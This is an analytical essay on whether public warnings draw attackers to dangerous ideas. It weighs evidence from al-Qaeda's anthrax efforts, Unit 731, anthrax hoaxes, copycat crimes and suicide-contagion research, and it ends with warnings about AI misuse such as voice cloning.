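The message, dated 15 April 1999, went to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's Military Committee. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna reproduce a long extract in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Al-Zawahiri begins by telling Atif that he has read most of a book and found it useful because it emphasises several important facts, and he lists four. The famous sentence is in the first, after a remark that the enemy started thinking about these weapons before the First World War. The others concern how destructive the weapons are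 and how hard it is to defend against them.

The sentence is less of a confession than it seems when quoted alone, because al-Zawahiri was taking notes on a book, not explaining how a weapons programme began. But the book could hardly have told him when al-Qaeda first noticed germ weapons, so he probably added that part himself. He may have overstated it to persuade Atif that the group had fallen behind, since he goes on to urge Atif to look for a specialist. However, the admission was embarrassing, and he had no obvious reason to credit his enemy with the idea if he didn't believe it.

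Al-Zawahiri also refers to "what we previously discussed", so the two men were already interested before he wrote. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, suggests that the book may have been an old reference work from a peace research institute. If it was, al-Qaeda's leaders heard their enemy worry about a kind of weapon and then read about it in a book that had been available for decades, as Bostrom's argument would predict.

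### Was it Cohen?

Al-Zawahiri does not name Cohen in the extract. Leitenberg makes the connection, writing that "other information" indicates that al-Zawahiri meant the broadcast. His note cites a personal communication from someone he does not name. Pita and Gunaratna, who cite Leitenberg, say only that it was "possibly" Cohen. They also repeat an allegation, again from Leitenberg's work, that a photograph of Cohen with the bag of sugar turned up in Afghanistan. Even if it did, that would not settle the matter, because a group already interested in anthrax might well have kept such a picture.

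Al-Zawahiri's remark that the enemy expressed its concerns "repeatedly" fits many speakers better than one. American officials had been suggesting since about 1990 that germ weapons were spreading to more states and even to terrorists. Cohen himself seems to have been thinking mainly of a state. The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997) shows that, nine days after the broadcast, he opened a briefing with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its efforts to deceive United Nations inspectors. A warning about Saddam Hussein could still have caught the attention of someone in Afghanistan.

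The dates also fit the theory poorly, though none is firm enough to rule out Cohen's influence. Leitenberg's 2005 monograph dates the start of al-Qaeda's work on germ weapons to "1997-98". Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, says 1997, which would leave only about six weeks for Cohen to have inspired it. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center reports that al-Qaeda "escalated" its chemical and biological programme after moving from Sudan to Afghanistan in 1996, which implies that the programme already existed. But that article gives this programme the code name and budget that Pita and Gunaratna assign to a project begun in 1999, so it may be treating separate efforts as one.

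### An older ambition

George Tenet, who was director of the CIA at the time, gave a different account. Pita and Gunaratna cite his memoir as saying that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after March 1995, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. If Tenet is right, al-Qaeda got the idea from an attack that no official could have kept secret. But he was writing about weapons of mass destruction in general, while most readers take al-Zawahiri's remark to be about germ weapons. The Tokyo attack could have interested the group in unconventional weapons, and American warnings could then have interested it in germ weapons in particular.

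Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, goes further and attributes the group's work on such weapons to a "longstanding ambition". She reports that it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. The group's leaders did not need a warning to interest them in mass killing, since bin Laden had declared in 1998, the year before al-Zawahiri's message, that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty.

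Al-Qaeda's earlier interest in uranium is compatible with al-Zawahiri's sentence, though it is sometimes offered as a refutation, because a group with a motive can still be looking for a method. The earlier interest does mean that the warnings made less difference. An organisation that was trying to buy uranium, and whose deputy leader was a surgeon, would probably have thought of disease sooner or later. The warnings may have saved it a year or two, or they may have raised the priority of germ weapons among options it was already considering.

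### Yogurt

Al-Zawahiri and Atif started their programme in May 1999. They called it *al-Zabadi*, or "yogurt", and gave it between $2,000 and $4,000.

Their first recruit was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani government research council. He travelled in Europe on al-Qaeda's behalf and wrote letters to al-Zawahiri complaining about the shortage of money and explaining why he had made so little progress. He had not obtained a strain that causes disease. According to Leitenberg, he was also unwilling to do any laboratory work himself. Al-Zawahiri, unhappy with his results and his attitude, dismissed him in 2000.

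Jemaah Islamiah, an allied group in South-East Asia, then supplied Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in biology. The 9/11 Commission reported that he spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar. The American invasion that October ended the work. Malaysian police arrested him in December and released him seven years later, saying he had shown remorse.

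Sources disagree about how far the two men got. Leitenberg obtained declassified copies of the papers that American forces had found near Kandahar, and he concludes that al-Qaeda appears never to have obtained a dangerous strain or reached the stage of laboratory work. By 2009 he was calling the effort "incompetent in the extreme". The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of its 2005 report to the US president on intelligence about such weapons, describes a programme that was "extensive, well-organized" and spread over several sites, two of them run by people with special training. It cites reporting that al-Qaeda had acquired several biological agents, perhaps as early as 1999, and had isolated one that the study calls only "Agent X", which Leitenberg takes to be anthrax.

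The WMD Commission weakens its own estimate by adding that questions remain about the reliability of this reporting. Leitenberg complains that it criticised the intelligence agencies for trusting bad informants while apparently relying on uncorroborated interrogations itself. He asked one of its members whether the claims about al-Qaeda deserved any less scepticism than the earlier claims about Iraq's germ weapons, and the member said no. Leitenberg is less convincing when he suggests that the programme may have looked advanced only because the agencies had known nothing about it before the war, because the commission reports that the agencies had already judged by then that al-Qaeda "probably" had a small quantity of Agent X.

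The lower estimate of what al-Qaeda achieved is better supported, because it rests on the group's own papers, though Harmouch states as fact that Ahmed and Sufaat obtained anthrax strains. The higher estimate of how hard the group tried may be closer to the truth. It replaced a failed recruit, turned to another organisation for help and set up a laboratory, so the starting budget is a poor guide to how serious the programme became. Both sides agree that al-Qaeda could not have killed large numbers of people with germs in 2001.

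The programme killed nobody, but it may still have added to expected harm. How much depends on how likely it was to succeed if the invasion had not stopped it. According to Leitenberg the chance was small, while according to the commission it was growing. The programme also did little to offset this harm by diverting resources from other attacks, since it took only a few thousand dollars and a couple of recruits and did not distract al-Qaeda from planning the attacks of 11 September.

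### Leitenberg's wider thesis

Leitenberg argues that for years American officials and their expert advisers advertised biological weapons (BW) to people who would otherwise have paid little attention to such weapons. Inflated predictions, he writes, "induced interest in BW in the wrong audiences".

Leitenberg begins with a change of vocabulary, which the Carnegie Endowment also noted in its review. Once people called every possible use of germ weapons "bioterrorism", they could attribute to terrorists abilities that only states had shown. Between 1995 and 2001, experts repeatedly said that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. In 1997, a Pentagon advisory board described chemical and biological weapons as relatively easy to obtain and extremely lethal. Leitenberg thinks a terrorist would have learned from all this that germ weapons were cheap and powerful and that his enemy dreaded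 them. Most of what the terrorist heard about how easy they were to make was wrong, but he would have had no way of knowing that.

By 2009 Leitenberg was stating the conclusion more strongly. He wrote that American discussion had "specifically provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts, and that the scaremongers would deserve much of the blame if a terrorist group ever succeeded with such a weapon. His evidence for the provocation was the same al-Zawahiri sentence as in 2005. It supports the claim that the warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention, but it does not show that there would have been no programme without them, as "specifically provoked" implies.

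Leitenberg also gives a reason to doubt that the effect was large. The warnings grew louder after 2001, when the government authorised $57 billion for defence against germ weapons and senior politicians called them the greatest threat in the world. If such warnings reliably attracted terrorists, several groups should have started work on germ weapons. Yet he reports no public indication that al-Qaeda resumed its work after December 2001, or that any other international terrorist group had begun any. Armies and intelligence services were hunting these groups, which may explain part of the lull. Aum Shinrikyo also fits the thesis badly, because its failed attempt to make germ weapons, between 1990 and 1993, came before most of the warnings he objects to.

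Harmouch, writing sixteen years later, finds more continued interest than Leitenberg did. She cites books and statements that al-Qaeda published between 2022 and 2025, and worries that new technology, including AI, has made the group's ambitions easier to carry out. But her evidence doesn't clearly favour Leitenberg's thesis. Al-Qaeda's writers were impressed by, among other things, the Covid-19 pandemic, which they described as an invisible enemy that had ruined the economies of major nations. They could have learned this from the news, without any official warnings about terrorism.

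His thesis is better supported where it concerns defenders. The director of the World Trade Center recalled that before September 2001 "the security people and others" were telling him that the threat was chemical and biological. He bought protective suits and training for his staff. But the warnings had evidently not reached everyone who could have acted on them. The Pentagon, whose head, Cohen, had given the most famous warning, was meanwhile selling off surplus laboratory equipment that congressional auditors later said could help people make germ weapons. Leitenberg notes that the sales began while Cohen was still in office.

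### The anthrax letters

On 12 September 2001 Cohen, by then out of office, predicted that al-Qaeda's next attack would use biological weapons. Within weeks, letters containing anthrax had made 22 people ill and killed five of them. Anyone who had warned of such an attack in the 1990s could reasonably say it had happened.

The anthrax letters showed that someone could prepare a deadly agent and kill strangers with it, so the danger described in the warnings, unlike red mercury, was real. But in August 2008 the FBI announced that the person responsible was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 27 years at the US Army's own institute for research on infectious diseases. Ivins had killed himself the week before, so the case was never tried, and in 2011 a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

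If the FBI was right about Ivins, the letters support a different warning from the one officials had given, which was about foreign terrorists with little training and cheap equipment. Leitenberg argues that Ivins was a professional with access to dangerous strains and ideal working conditions, so his case is very weak evidence of what al-Qaeda could do. The biodefence funding that followed may also have a drawback, since it puts more people in jobs with the kind of access Ivins had.

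Bruce Ivins, whom the Justice Department blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had studied anthrax for two decades, so he was not drawn to it by Defense Secretary William Cohen's televised warning with a bag of sugar in 1997. Public alarm may still have influenced him. The Justice Department suggested that he wanted to rescue a failing vaccine programme, and a scare would help the programme only if people were ready to fear anthrax. This is weak evidence, because it is the prosecution's theory about the motive of a man who has died. The people who mailed hoax letters in 1998 had no anthrax, and they are better compared with copycats than with weapons scientists.

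### A ban as an advertisement

The deadliest case began with a treaty. In June 1925 diplomats in Geneva agreed to prohibit the use of poison gas in war and extended the prohibition to "bacteriological methods of warfare". Gas had already killed tens of thousands of soldiers, but germ warfare had achieved almost nothing apart from some German sabotage of livestock during the First World War, so that part of the ban was mainly aimed at weapons that might be developed later.

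In the usual account, which Sheldon Harris gives in *Factories of Death* (1994), the Japanese army doctor Shiro Ishii concluded from the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on germ warfare that it must be effective, since nobody would outlaw a weapon that didn't work. Ishii toured Europe and America from 1928 to 1930, then came home and pressed the army to take up germ warfare. In occupied Manchuria he built what became Unit 731. According to testimony at a Soviet trial in 1949, its staff killed at least 3,000 prisoners in experiments. Japanese forces also spread disease among Chinese civilians, and estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

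The order of events is consistent with this account, and the reasoning is plausible. The protocol was a nearly perfect example of a warning without details, and an ambitious officer could have cited it to persuade sceptical superiors that the great powers took germ weapons seriously.

There is much less evidence that Ishii actually thought this way than there is for al-Zawahiri. Ishii's unit burned its records in August 1945, and most of what historians know about his early ideas comes from what he and his colleagues said afterwards. By then they were trying to avoid prosecution, and the Americans gave them immunity in exchange for their data. Ishii therefore had a reason to say that diplomats in Geneva gave him the idea.

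Ishii had plenty of other encouragement. He told his superiors that rival powers were already preparing for germ warfare, and some were. France had begun research before the protocol existed. He also argued that such weapons suited a country short of metals and oil. Above all, the conquest of Manchuria in 1931 gave him money, secrecy and prisoners, without which the protocol would have got him very little. An ambitious microbiologist could have found the idea in the scientific literature, so the ban more plausibly gave him a good argument for germ weapons than the idea itself.

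### Lies meant for Moscow

In *Cassidy's Run* (2000), the journalist David Wise describes an American operation to mislead Soviet weapons scientists during the Cold War. Soviet intelligence believed that Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, was its spy. Over several years he handed over documents about nerve gas in which the FBI and the army had mixed true and false information. They hoped that Soviet chemists would waste years on a project at which the Americans had already failed. Wise raises the possibility that the operation instead spurred the chemists to produce better weapons.

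In the article *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported that around the time President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the FBI used double agents to persuade Moscow that the United States was secretly working on them. Garthoff suggested that this deception may have encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own programme.

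The Soviet programme certainly expanded. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning germ weapons in 1975 and violated it from the start, building what the foreword to Leitenberg's monograph calls the largest such programme in history. It is much less certain that the deception contributed. Moscow had been working on these weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov was urging Soviet leaders to exploit genetic engineering, which would have been a strong reason to expand even without a double agent. The Russian military archives that might show how Soviet leaders weighed the reports remain closed.

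Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who emigrated to America in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. The deception was meant to cause this disbelief, but Soviet officials tended to assume that Americans lied about weapons, so these scientists might have disbelieved Nixon anyway.

This case also differs from al-Qaeda's because Soviet scientists already knew that germs and nerve gas could be weapons. If the false reports had an effect, it was to make the Soviet Union afraid of falling behind. A public warning can cause the same fear when a government describes its own research into a threat, because a rival may mistake defensive work for preparation to attack. But the Cold War case is weak evidence about whether drawing attention to a weapon leads others to pursue it.

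### Grading the cases

The table separates Cohen's broadcast from American warnings in general, because the evidence for them is so different.

| Case | Did it draw the attacker's attention? | Did it cause the attempt? | Did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's broadcast and al-Qaeda | Possibly, on the word of an unnamed informant | Unproven | No deaths |
| American warnings in general and al-Qaeda | Probably, by al-Zawahiri's own account | Perhaps in part; the wish for such weapons was older | No deaths, but some added risk |
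| The Geneva Protocol and Ishii | Plausibly, according to later accounts | At most in part | Thousands of deaths at the least, with only a speculative share due to the protocol |
| American deception and Soviet weapons | No, because Moscow was already interested | Not the start of the programme; its expansion is unproven | At least 66 deaths in an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, with no established link to the deception |

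The evidence that a warning prompted the programme is better for al-Zawahiri's, which killed nobody, than for Unit 731, which killed thousands. Al-Zawahiri left a dated message about his programme, but the evidence for Unit 731 is a story about the reasoning of its founder, Ishii. Anyone who cites Ishii to show how much damage a warning can do is therefore treating that story as if it were as good evidence as al-Zawahiri's message.

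These cases also cannot show how often warnings have this effect. Historians notice a warning when a weapons programme follows it, and have no reason to write about the many warnings that attracted nobody. They are likely to miss some that did attract attackers, because few attackers record where they got an idea and even fewer of those records become public.

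## What copycat research shows about publicity

A copycat effect is a rise in an act after publicity about similar acts. Researchers who study it have counts, which historians of weapons programmes lack. Police count arrests and health authorities count deaths whether or not such acts have been in the news. Counts from months without publicity give a rough idea of what would have happened without it.

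Most copycat research concerns publicity about acts already committed. A warning without details will probably have a smaller effect, because it doesn't give readers a template to imitate. A few cases are more like warnings, and in the closest one the publicity was itself a warning, but that case also has some of the worst data.

### Glue-sniffing in Denver

In 1959 police in Pueblo, Colorado, and Tucson, Arizona, arrested some children for sniffing glue. On 2 August the *Denver Post*'s Sunday magazine warned its readers about the habit. Its reporters had apparently found no cases in Denver, because their story opened with a child accidentally affected by fumes in a badly ventilated basement. According to *How to launch a nationwide drug menace* (Brecher, 1972), Denver police had investigated about 50 cases by the following June. Officials responded by warning that the fumes could kill, and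 arrests rose from 95 in 1960 to 278 in 1961. Arrests also rose in New York, where the *New York Times* ran a story about glue-sniffing in October 1961. Police there made 778 arrests in the next fifteen months and 2,003 in 1963.

Brecher concludes that the enemies of glue-sniffing "popularized the custom all by themselves". His best evidence is a comparison with gasoline, which he says was the solvent children most often sniffed at the start of the 1960s. A national campaign targeted glue but not gasoline. By 1969, 7.1% of 47,182 Utah pupils who answered a questionnaire had tried sniffing glue, while gasoline-sniffing, so far as Brecher could determine, was no more popular than before. If he is right, a growing taste for fumes in general does not explain the spread of glue-sniffing. But he gives no counts for gasoline, and police who were not looking for it would have missed much of any increase.

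The arrest figures have the opposite problem, because police who have read about a menace go looking for it. Denver police repeatedly raided glue-sniffers in 1960 and 1961, although no law yet forbade the habit, and recorded the arrests as drunkenness. Two Colorado doctors whom Brecher quotes counted only 130 children arrested over two years, but there were 373 arrests in 1960 and 1961. Unless the doctors were counting a different period, police must have arrested many children more than once, which may explain part of the increase.

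A bigger difficulty is that glue-sniffing was older than Brecher thought. He had found no printed mention of it before 1959. But four days after the Denver article, Coates (1959), in *Here Is How Stupid One Can Easily Get*, told Los Angeles readers that an "old 'fad'" was making a comeback. Coates recalled an outbreak two years earlier in the suburb of Bellflower that had put children in hospital and led parents to call town meetings. That outbreak happened without a national campaign, and Coates believed that teenagers learned about the habit only from one another. He trusted that once they had the facts they would "limit their use of glue to making model airplanes". White (2014), in *Early Inhalant Intoxication*, also dates the first craze to the late 1950s.

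Glue-sniffing was already spreading through the West, and it might have reached Denver from Pueblo without the *Post*'s coverage. The publicity may well have made it arrive sooner and spread faster, but that is a smaller effect than Brecher claims. Some of the new sniffers had also switched from other substances. Of twelve boys interviewed in Salt Lake City in 1962, seven had inhaled other fumes before, usually gasoline.

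These articles also went beyond a general warning. The *Post* explained one way to misuse glue, printed a photograph of a young man demonstrating it, and said the effects were much like getting drunk. *Time* quoted a 14-year-old who called it simple, cheap and quick. A child who read either article learned a technique, so we can't tell from the Denver case what would have happened if the newspapers had told parents only that some children were misusing glue.

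### A billion dollars of warnings

Between 1998 and 2004 the US government spent nearly $1 billion on advertisements urging people aged 9 to 18 not to use drugs. Congress required an evaluation, which Robert Hornik and his colleagues published in 2008 and *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises. Interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample of young people in four rounds, with 8,117 in the first and 5,126 in the last. They played recent advertisements on a laptop and asked who remembered seeing them. The researchers then followed those who had not used marijuana to see whether the ones who had seen more advertisements were less likely to start.

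In a study of an anti-drug advertising campaign, about 94% of the sample remembered seeing anti-drug messages at least monthly, but marijuana use was the same in 2004 as in 2000. Some results suggested that the campaign had backfired. Among those who saw fewer than four advertisements a month, 82.3% said in the next survey round that they would definitely avoid marijuana, compared with 78.4% of those who saw twelve or more. Between the last two rounds, those who saw more advertisements were also slightly more likely to start using marijuana.

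Hornik and Jacobsohn call this evidence tentative, and that seems right. Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, so teenagers who remembered many of them may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers' adjustments missed. Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign* quotes congressional auditors who reported higher rates of starting drug use in one round, and over the whole campaign in certain subgroups, such as girls. Some subgroups will show bad results by chance if researchers check enough of them.

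Teenagers probably knew about marijuana before they saw the advertisements, so if the advertisements did backfire, it was probably for another reason. Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that the campaign implied that drug use was common, so viewers concluded that their friends were doing it. Warnings about crime could have the same effect. A swindler who hears that voice cloning is widespread learns that other swindlers think it's worth doing.

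Other campaigns have had better results. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimates that an anti-smoking campaign prevented 348,398 young Americans from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. But *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, which followed school-leavers into adulthood, found no evidence that exposure to such campaigns affected whether they took up smoking. Warning people against a habit they already know about seems to have at most a modest effect, which can either discourage or encourage the habit.

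This is only partly reassuring about misuse warnings. People who see an anti-drug advertisement learn that they will hurt themselves, which gives them a reason to stop. But an attacker who reads a warning about a weapon learns that he could use it to hurt other people, and that may be what he wants.

### Anthrax hoaxes

Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with links to white-supremacist groups, wanted to alert Americans to the threat of Iraqi germ weapons. His arrest on 18 February 1998, after he allegedly threatened to release "military-grade anthrax" in Las Vegas, made headlines. The material turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain, but a series of anthrax hoaxes followed. Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, blames sensational coverage for making anthrax popular "among potential perpetrators". He reports that the FBI used to open about a dozen investigations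 a year into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but opened 74 in 1997 and 181 in 1998. About 80% of the incidents were hoaxes.

These figures suggest that publicity mattered, but they don't show that the publicity about Harris mattered most. The total was already six times the usual number in 1997, the year before Harris's arrest. Cameron, Pate and colleagues, who worked on the same database of incidents as Tucker, date the main wave of hoaxes from October 1998, eight months after the arrest. *Anthrax! Scary, Costly, Real* (1999) counts more than 20 threats in the last three months of that year, and Cameron and colleagues count 81 in the United States in 1999. The coverage of Harris may have set off a small first wave, and news of each hoax may then have encouraged the next.

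Officials were also talking about anthrax throughout this period. William Cohen had held up his bag of sugar three months before the arrest, and Cameron and colleagues call senior policymakers' attention to such terrorism since 1995 unprecedented. The hoaxes are therefore the copycat case closest in subject to the warnings that al-Zawahiri noticed. But nobody can tell how much the officials' statements, the coverage of Harris and the coverage of earlier hoaxes each contributed to them.

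Better record-keeping explains some of the increase. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that internet searches made incidents easier to find, particularly in American local news. Anxious officials may also have reported pranks they would once have ignored. Still, many incidents were disruptive enough that newspapers would probably have covered them in any year. In January 1999 a student in Elma, New York, who reportedly wanted the day off, made an anthrax threat that kept around 700 students in quarantine for nearly ten hours.

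His prank depended on other people's fear. School staff who had never heard of anthrax as a weapon would have had little reason to quarantine anybody. The publicity had brought anthrax to his mind and also made people afraid enough of the word to close a school over it. A warning that frightens the public lets hoaxers cause this kind of disruption even if it brings them no closer to having the weapon.

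### Poisoned capsules and a television film

In the autumn of 1982 someone killed seven people in the Chicago area by putting cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller. Time's *Copycats Are on the Prowl*, published that Halloween, reported that the Food and Drug Administration had counted 270 suspected cases of product tampering in the month after the deaths. The agency judged that only 36 of them, or 13%, were real. Frightened consumers had blamed poison for ordinary headaches and nausea. When Time retold the story in 2009, it described all 270 cases as tampering and didn't mention that the agency had judged only 36 to be real.

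Even the figure of 36 may overstate the copycat effect. *Time* gave no figure for an ordinary month, so some of these tamperings might have happened without the murders. The encyclopedia entry *Product Tampering* says many of the later incidents were fakes, often staged by people who wanted attention. None of the copycats had killed anyone by Halloween, though a man in Colorado needed emergency surgery after taking a poisoned painkiller. HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) records a fatal copycat poisoning in New York in 1986, after Tylenol's maker, Johnson & Johnson, had introduced sealed packaging. Tucker links a peak in chemical hoaxes that year to the new Tylenol poisonings.

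A film about a fictional crime can have a similar effect. On 13 December 1966, the American network NBC broadcast *The Doomsday Flight*, written by Rod Serling, in which a man hides a bomb on an airliner and telephones the airline to demand money. SlashFilm's *How The Twilight Zone's Rod Serling Accidentally Started A Bomb Threat Epidemic*, which draws on a guide to that series, says that the first imitator called before the film had finished and that airlines received eight threats in six days. Christine VanDeVelde's *The Power of Social Modeling* claims instead that such extortion attempts rose eight-fold. Eight threats would be an eight-fold rise only if airlines normally received one in six days, and neither account gives the normal rate.

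The repeat broadcasts provide better evidence. In August 1971 John Shaffer, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, wrote to 500 television stations asking them not to show the film. Only 20 agreed, according to SlashFilm. Shaffer wrote that telephoned bomb threats to local airlines rose "significantly" each time it was on, according to press reports quoted in Refused Classification's *Censorship of Skyjacked (1972)*. If so, coincidence is unlikely, because the rise would have had to happen by chance in several places on different dates. But Shaffer was arguing for the film's withdrawal, and the reports give none of his figures.

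The film reached one capable criminal. In May 1971 a man calling himself "Mr Brown" extorted $500,000 from the Australian airline Qantas with a bomb hoax that followed its plot. Peter Macari, who was later jailed for the crime, had watched the film two months earlier and remarked that it "would be a good way to make money". The judge thought it was clear that the film had given him the idea. Police were inclined to believe that he was already considering a bomb extortion when he saw it, in which case it only helped him choose a method. Serling told reporters he was sorry and hadn't realised there were "that many kooks in the woodwork".

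### Telling a real rise from an apparent one

Suppose a town averages 40 burglaries a month. Its newspaper describes a new way to break into houses, and the next month there are 52. Before blaming the newspaper for the 30% rise, a researcher has to rule out several other explanations.

**Better reporting.** Householders who read the article may have checked their windows and called the police about scratches they would once have ignored. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting something that officials record whether or not the public is interested, such as deaths rather than complaints. If only complaints are available, someone can investigate each one, as the Food and Drug Administration did in 1982, but the result is useful only if earlier complaints were investigated the same way.

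**Coincidence.** If burglaries happen independently of one another, chance alone will produce 52 or more in about one month in 25. A researcher who looked at the month after each of 25 articles should therefore expect to find one such jump even if the articles had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing the articles before looking at the burglaries and combining the results for many articles. They also use interrupted time series analysis, in which they estimate the trend and seasonal pattern from the period before an article, project both forward, and compare the projection with what happened.

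The article and the later burglaries might have a common cause, such as a gang that was already at work. This is the main worry about Denver, where the reporters were responding to a habit that had already appeared in nearby towns. The best check is to look at similar towns where the newspaper isn't sold. The case for imitation is also stronger if burglaries rise more when coverage is heavier. *The Werther effect following the suicides of three korean celebrities (2017–2018)* credits a researcher named Phillips with a similar finding in 1974, that suicides in the United States rose more when the press gave a suicide more publicity.

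**Displacement.** Burglars who used to force doors may have switched to the new method. To check, the researcher has to count all burglaries as well as those of the new kind. If the new kind rises by 12 and the others fall by 12, the newspaper report has changed the method but not the number of burglaries. Burglars can also bring forward crimes they would have committed later, and a study that stops after four weeks will miss the months afterward when the total falls below normal.

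### Suicide reporting

Research on suicide comes closest to meeting these standards, because officials register deaths regardless of news coverage and researchers have studied many separate episodes of publicity. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on the imitation of violence, calls suicide the best-established case. Copycat suicide is known as the Werther effect, after the hero of the Goethe novel that Bostrom uses to illustrate a bad role model.

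The most careful summary is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), a meta-analysis, or pooled analysis of earlier studies, in the medical journal *BMJ*. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues looked for studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news reports, over no more than two months. They found 31 and based their main results on the 20 with only a moderate risk of bias. They report the results as rate ratios, where 1.13 means 113 deaths for every 100 expected.

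| Publicity | Deaths counted | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| A celebrity's suicide, with the method reported | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| Suicide in general, for each extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

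The first two results suggest that publicity did more than lead people to switch methods, since switching alone would not have raised the total. Extra deaths by the reported method cannot easily account for the whole increase either. If that method normally accounts for 20% of suicides, a 30% rise in it would add only 6% to the total, less than half of the 13% that the researchers found. This is a rough check, because the two figures come from different sets of studies. Celebrity coverage therefore seems to have led to deaths by other methods too, perhaps because readers identified with the person who died. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also suggest that reporting a method makes it come to mind more readily, the mechanism Bostrom proposes for attention hazards. The follow-up was too short to show whether some of these people would otherwise have died later in the year.

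The 13% estimate is probably somewhat too high. Studies with small or negative results seemed to be missing from the literature, possibly because researchers had not published them. The estimate fell to 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added studies with a serious risk of bias, and also when they kept only one of three studies about the actor Robin Williams. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. Coverage of entertainers' deaths was associated with a 17% increase, compared with 8% for other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians most people had probably never heard of.

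The result for general reporting matters most for warnings, because such coverage can discuss suicide without presenting a famous example. An extra article had no detectable effect. This is some evidence that attention has little effect without an example to copy, but the evidence is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. The interval is for a single article, and 20 extra articles that each had the effect at the top of it would together raise suicides by about 17%. The studies also combined different kinds of coverage. Articles about people who coped with a crisis, which earlier research links to fewer suicides, may have offset the harm done by others.

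Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also excluded 19 papers about methods that were just emerging, for practical reasons that included the longer periods such studies usually cover. But publicity is most likely to have given readers a new idea in these cases. The meta-analysis therefore measures what happens when the news draws attention to something people already know about, and it can't be used to estimate how much worse the effect of a new idea would be.

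Later reviews agree on the direction of the effect but measure it less carefully. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* (Domaradzki, 2021) reviewed 108 papers and concluded that the vast majority supported a causal link. *New research on media coverage of mental illness and suicide* (Calvo Satorres, 2023) found the effect in 11 of 15 studies of social media. Such tallies depend heavily on which studies the reviewer includes and what counts as a positive result. Steven Stack, a co-author of the *BMJ* paper, had earlier combined findings from 55 studies and reported that only 36% showed an effect.

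### Cheap acts and difficult ones

Publicity most clearly increases acts that are cheap and easy. In 1999 Cameron and colleagues recorded 83 incidents involving anthrax worldwide, of which 82 were hoaxes and one was an attempt to acquire it. Very few people could make an anthrax weapon, but a hoax call was within reach of anyone who could follow the news. The callers who imitated *The Doomsday Flight* likewise needed only a telephone, and the tube of glue Coates had analysed cost ten cents.

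Suicide takes no rare skill, and a great many people have already thought about it, so it is not the exception that its gravity might suggest. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite a survey estimating that 9.4 million American adults, or 4%, had seriously considered it in the previous twelve months. A front-page story will reach many of them. With germ weapons, very few people have the motive and the ability and lack only the idea.

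Publicity could affect difficult acts without researchers being able to detect it. Celebrity coverage raises suicides by the reported method by 30%. If there were normally one serious attempt at a certain weapon every two years, and constant publicity raised that rate by the same proportion, there would be about one extra attempt every seven years, which nobody could distinguish from chance. If the weapon were terrible enough, that one attempt could still matter more than all the hoaxes.

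The engineer who wants to warn people about voice cloning should therefore expect some imitators, since swindlers who clone voices need little more than the hoaxers did. If a minister warns of a new germ weapon, the counts can't show whether anyone will try to build it. They do suggest that he should expect hoaxes, which Cameron and colleagues note often require a full emergency response.

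## Public warnings about AI misuse and what attackers did

AI researchers took up Bostrom's worry in the late 2010s. In 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that publicly warned how criminals, terrorists and states might misuse the technology. The next year Ovadya and Whittlestone applied the idea of attention hazards to voice cloning and divided the path from a new technology to lasting harm into three stages. First, attackers must know about the technology and believe it can help them. Second, they must be able to turn it into a working tool. Third, the tool must be worth the trouble, or at least seem so to them, or they will drop it.

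A warning without details mostly affects the first stage, in which attackers learn that a misuse is possible. Ovadya and Whittlestone expect attackers who already use a closely related method to pass this stage more easily. For example, people who spread doctored recordings will probably notice a demonstration of voice cloning. Some attackers were already past this stage by 2019. Their paper cites financial crimes involving synthetic voices, so it can't have given the first such swindlers the idea.

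Other technologies remain hard to use for years. Face2Face, which changes a person's expression on video in real time, had existed for three years without anyone making it into an easy-to-use product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone think this made harmful use vastly less likely. When a researcher says that nobody has misused a technique yet, it may be that no attacker has heard of it, or that several have almost got it working. A warning could matter a great deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

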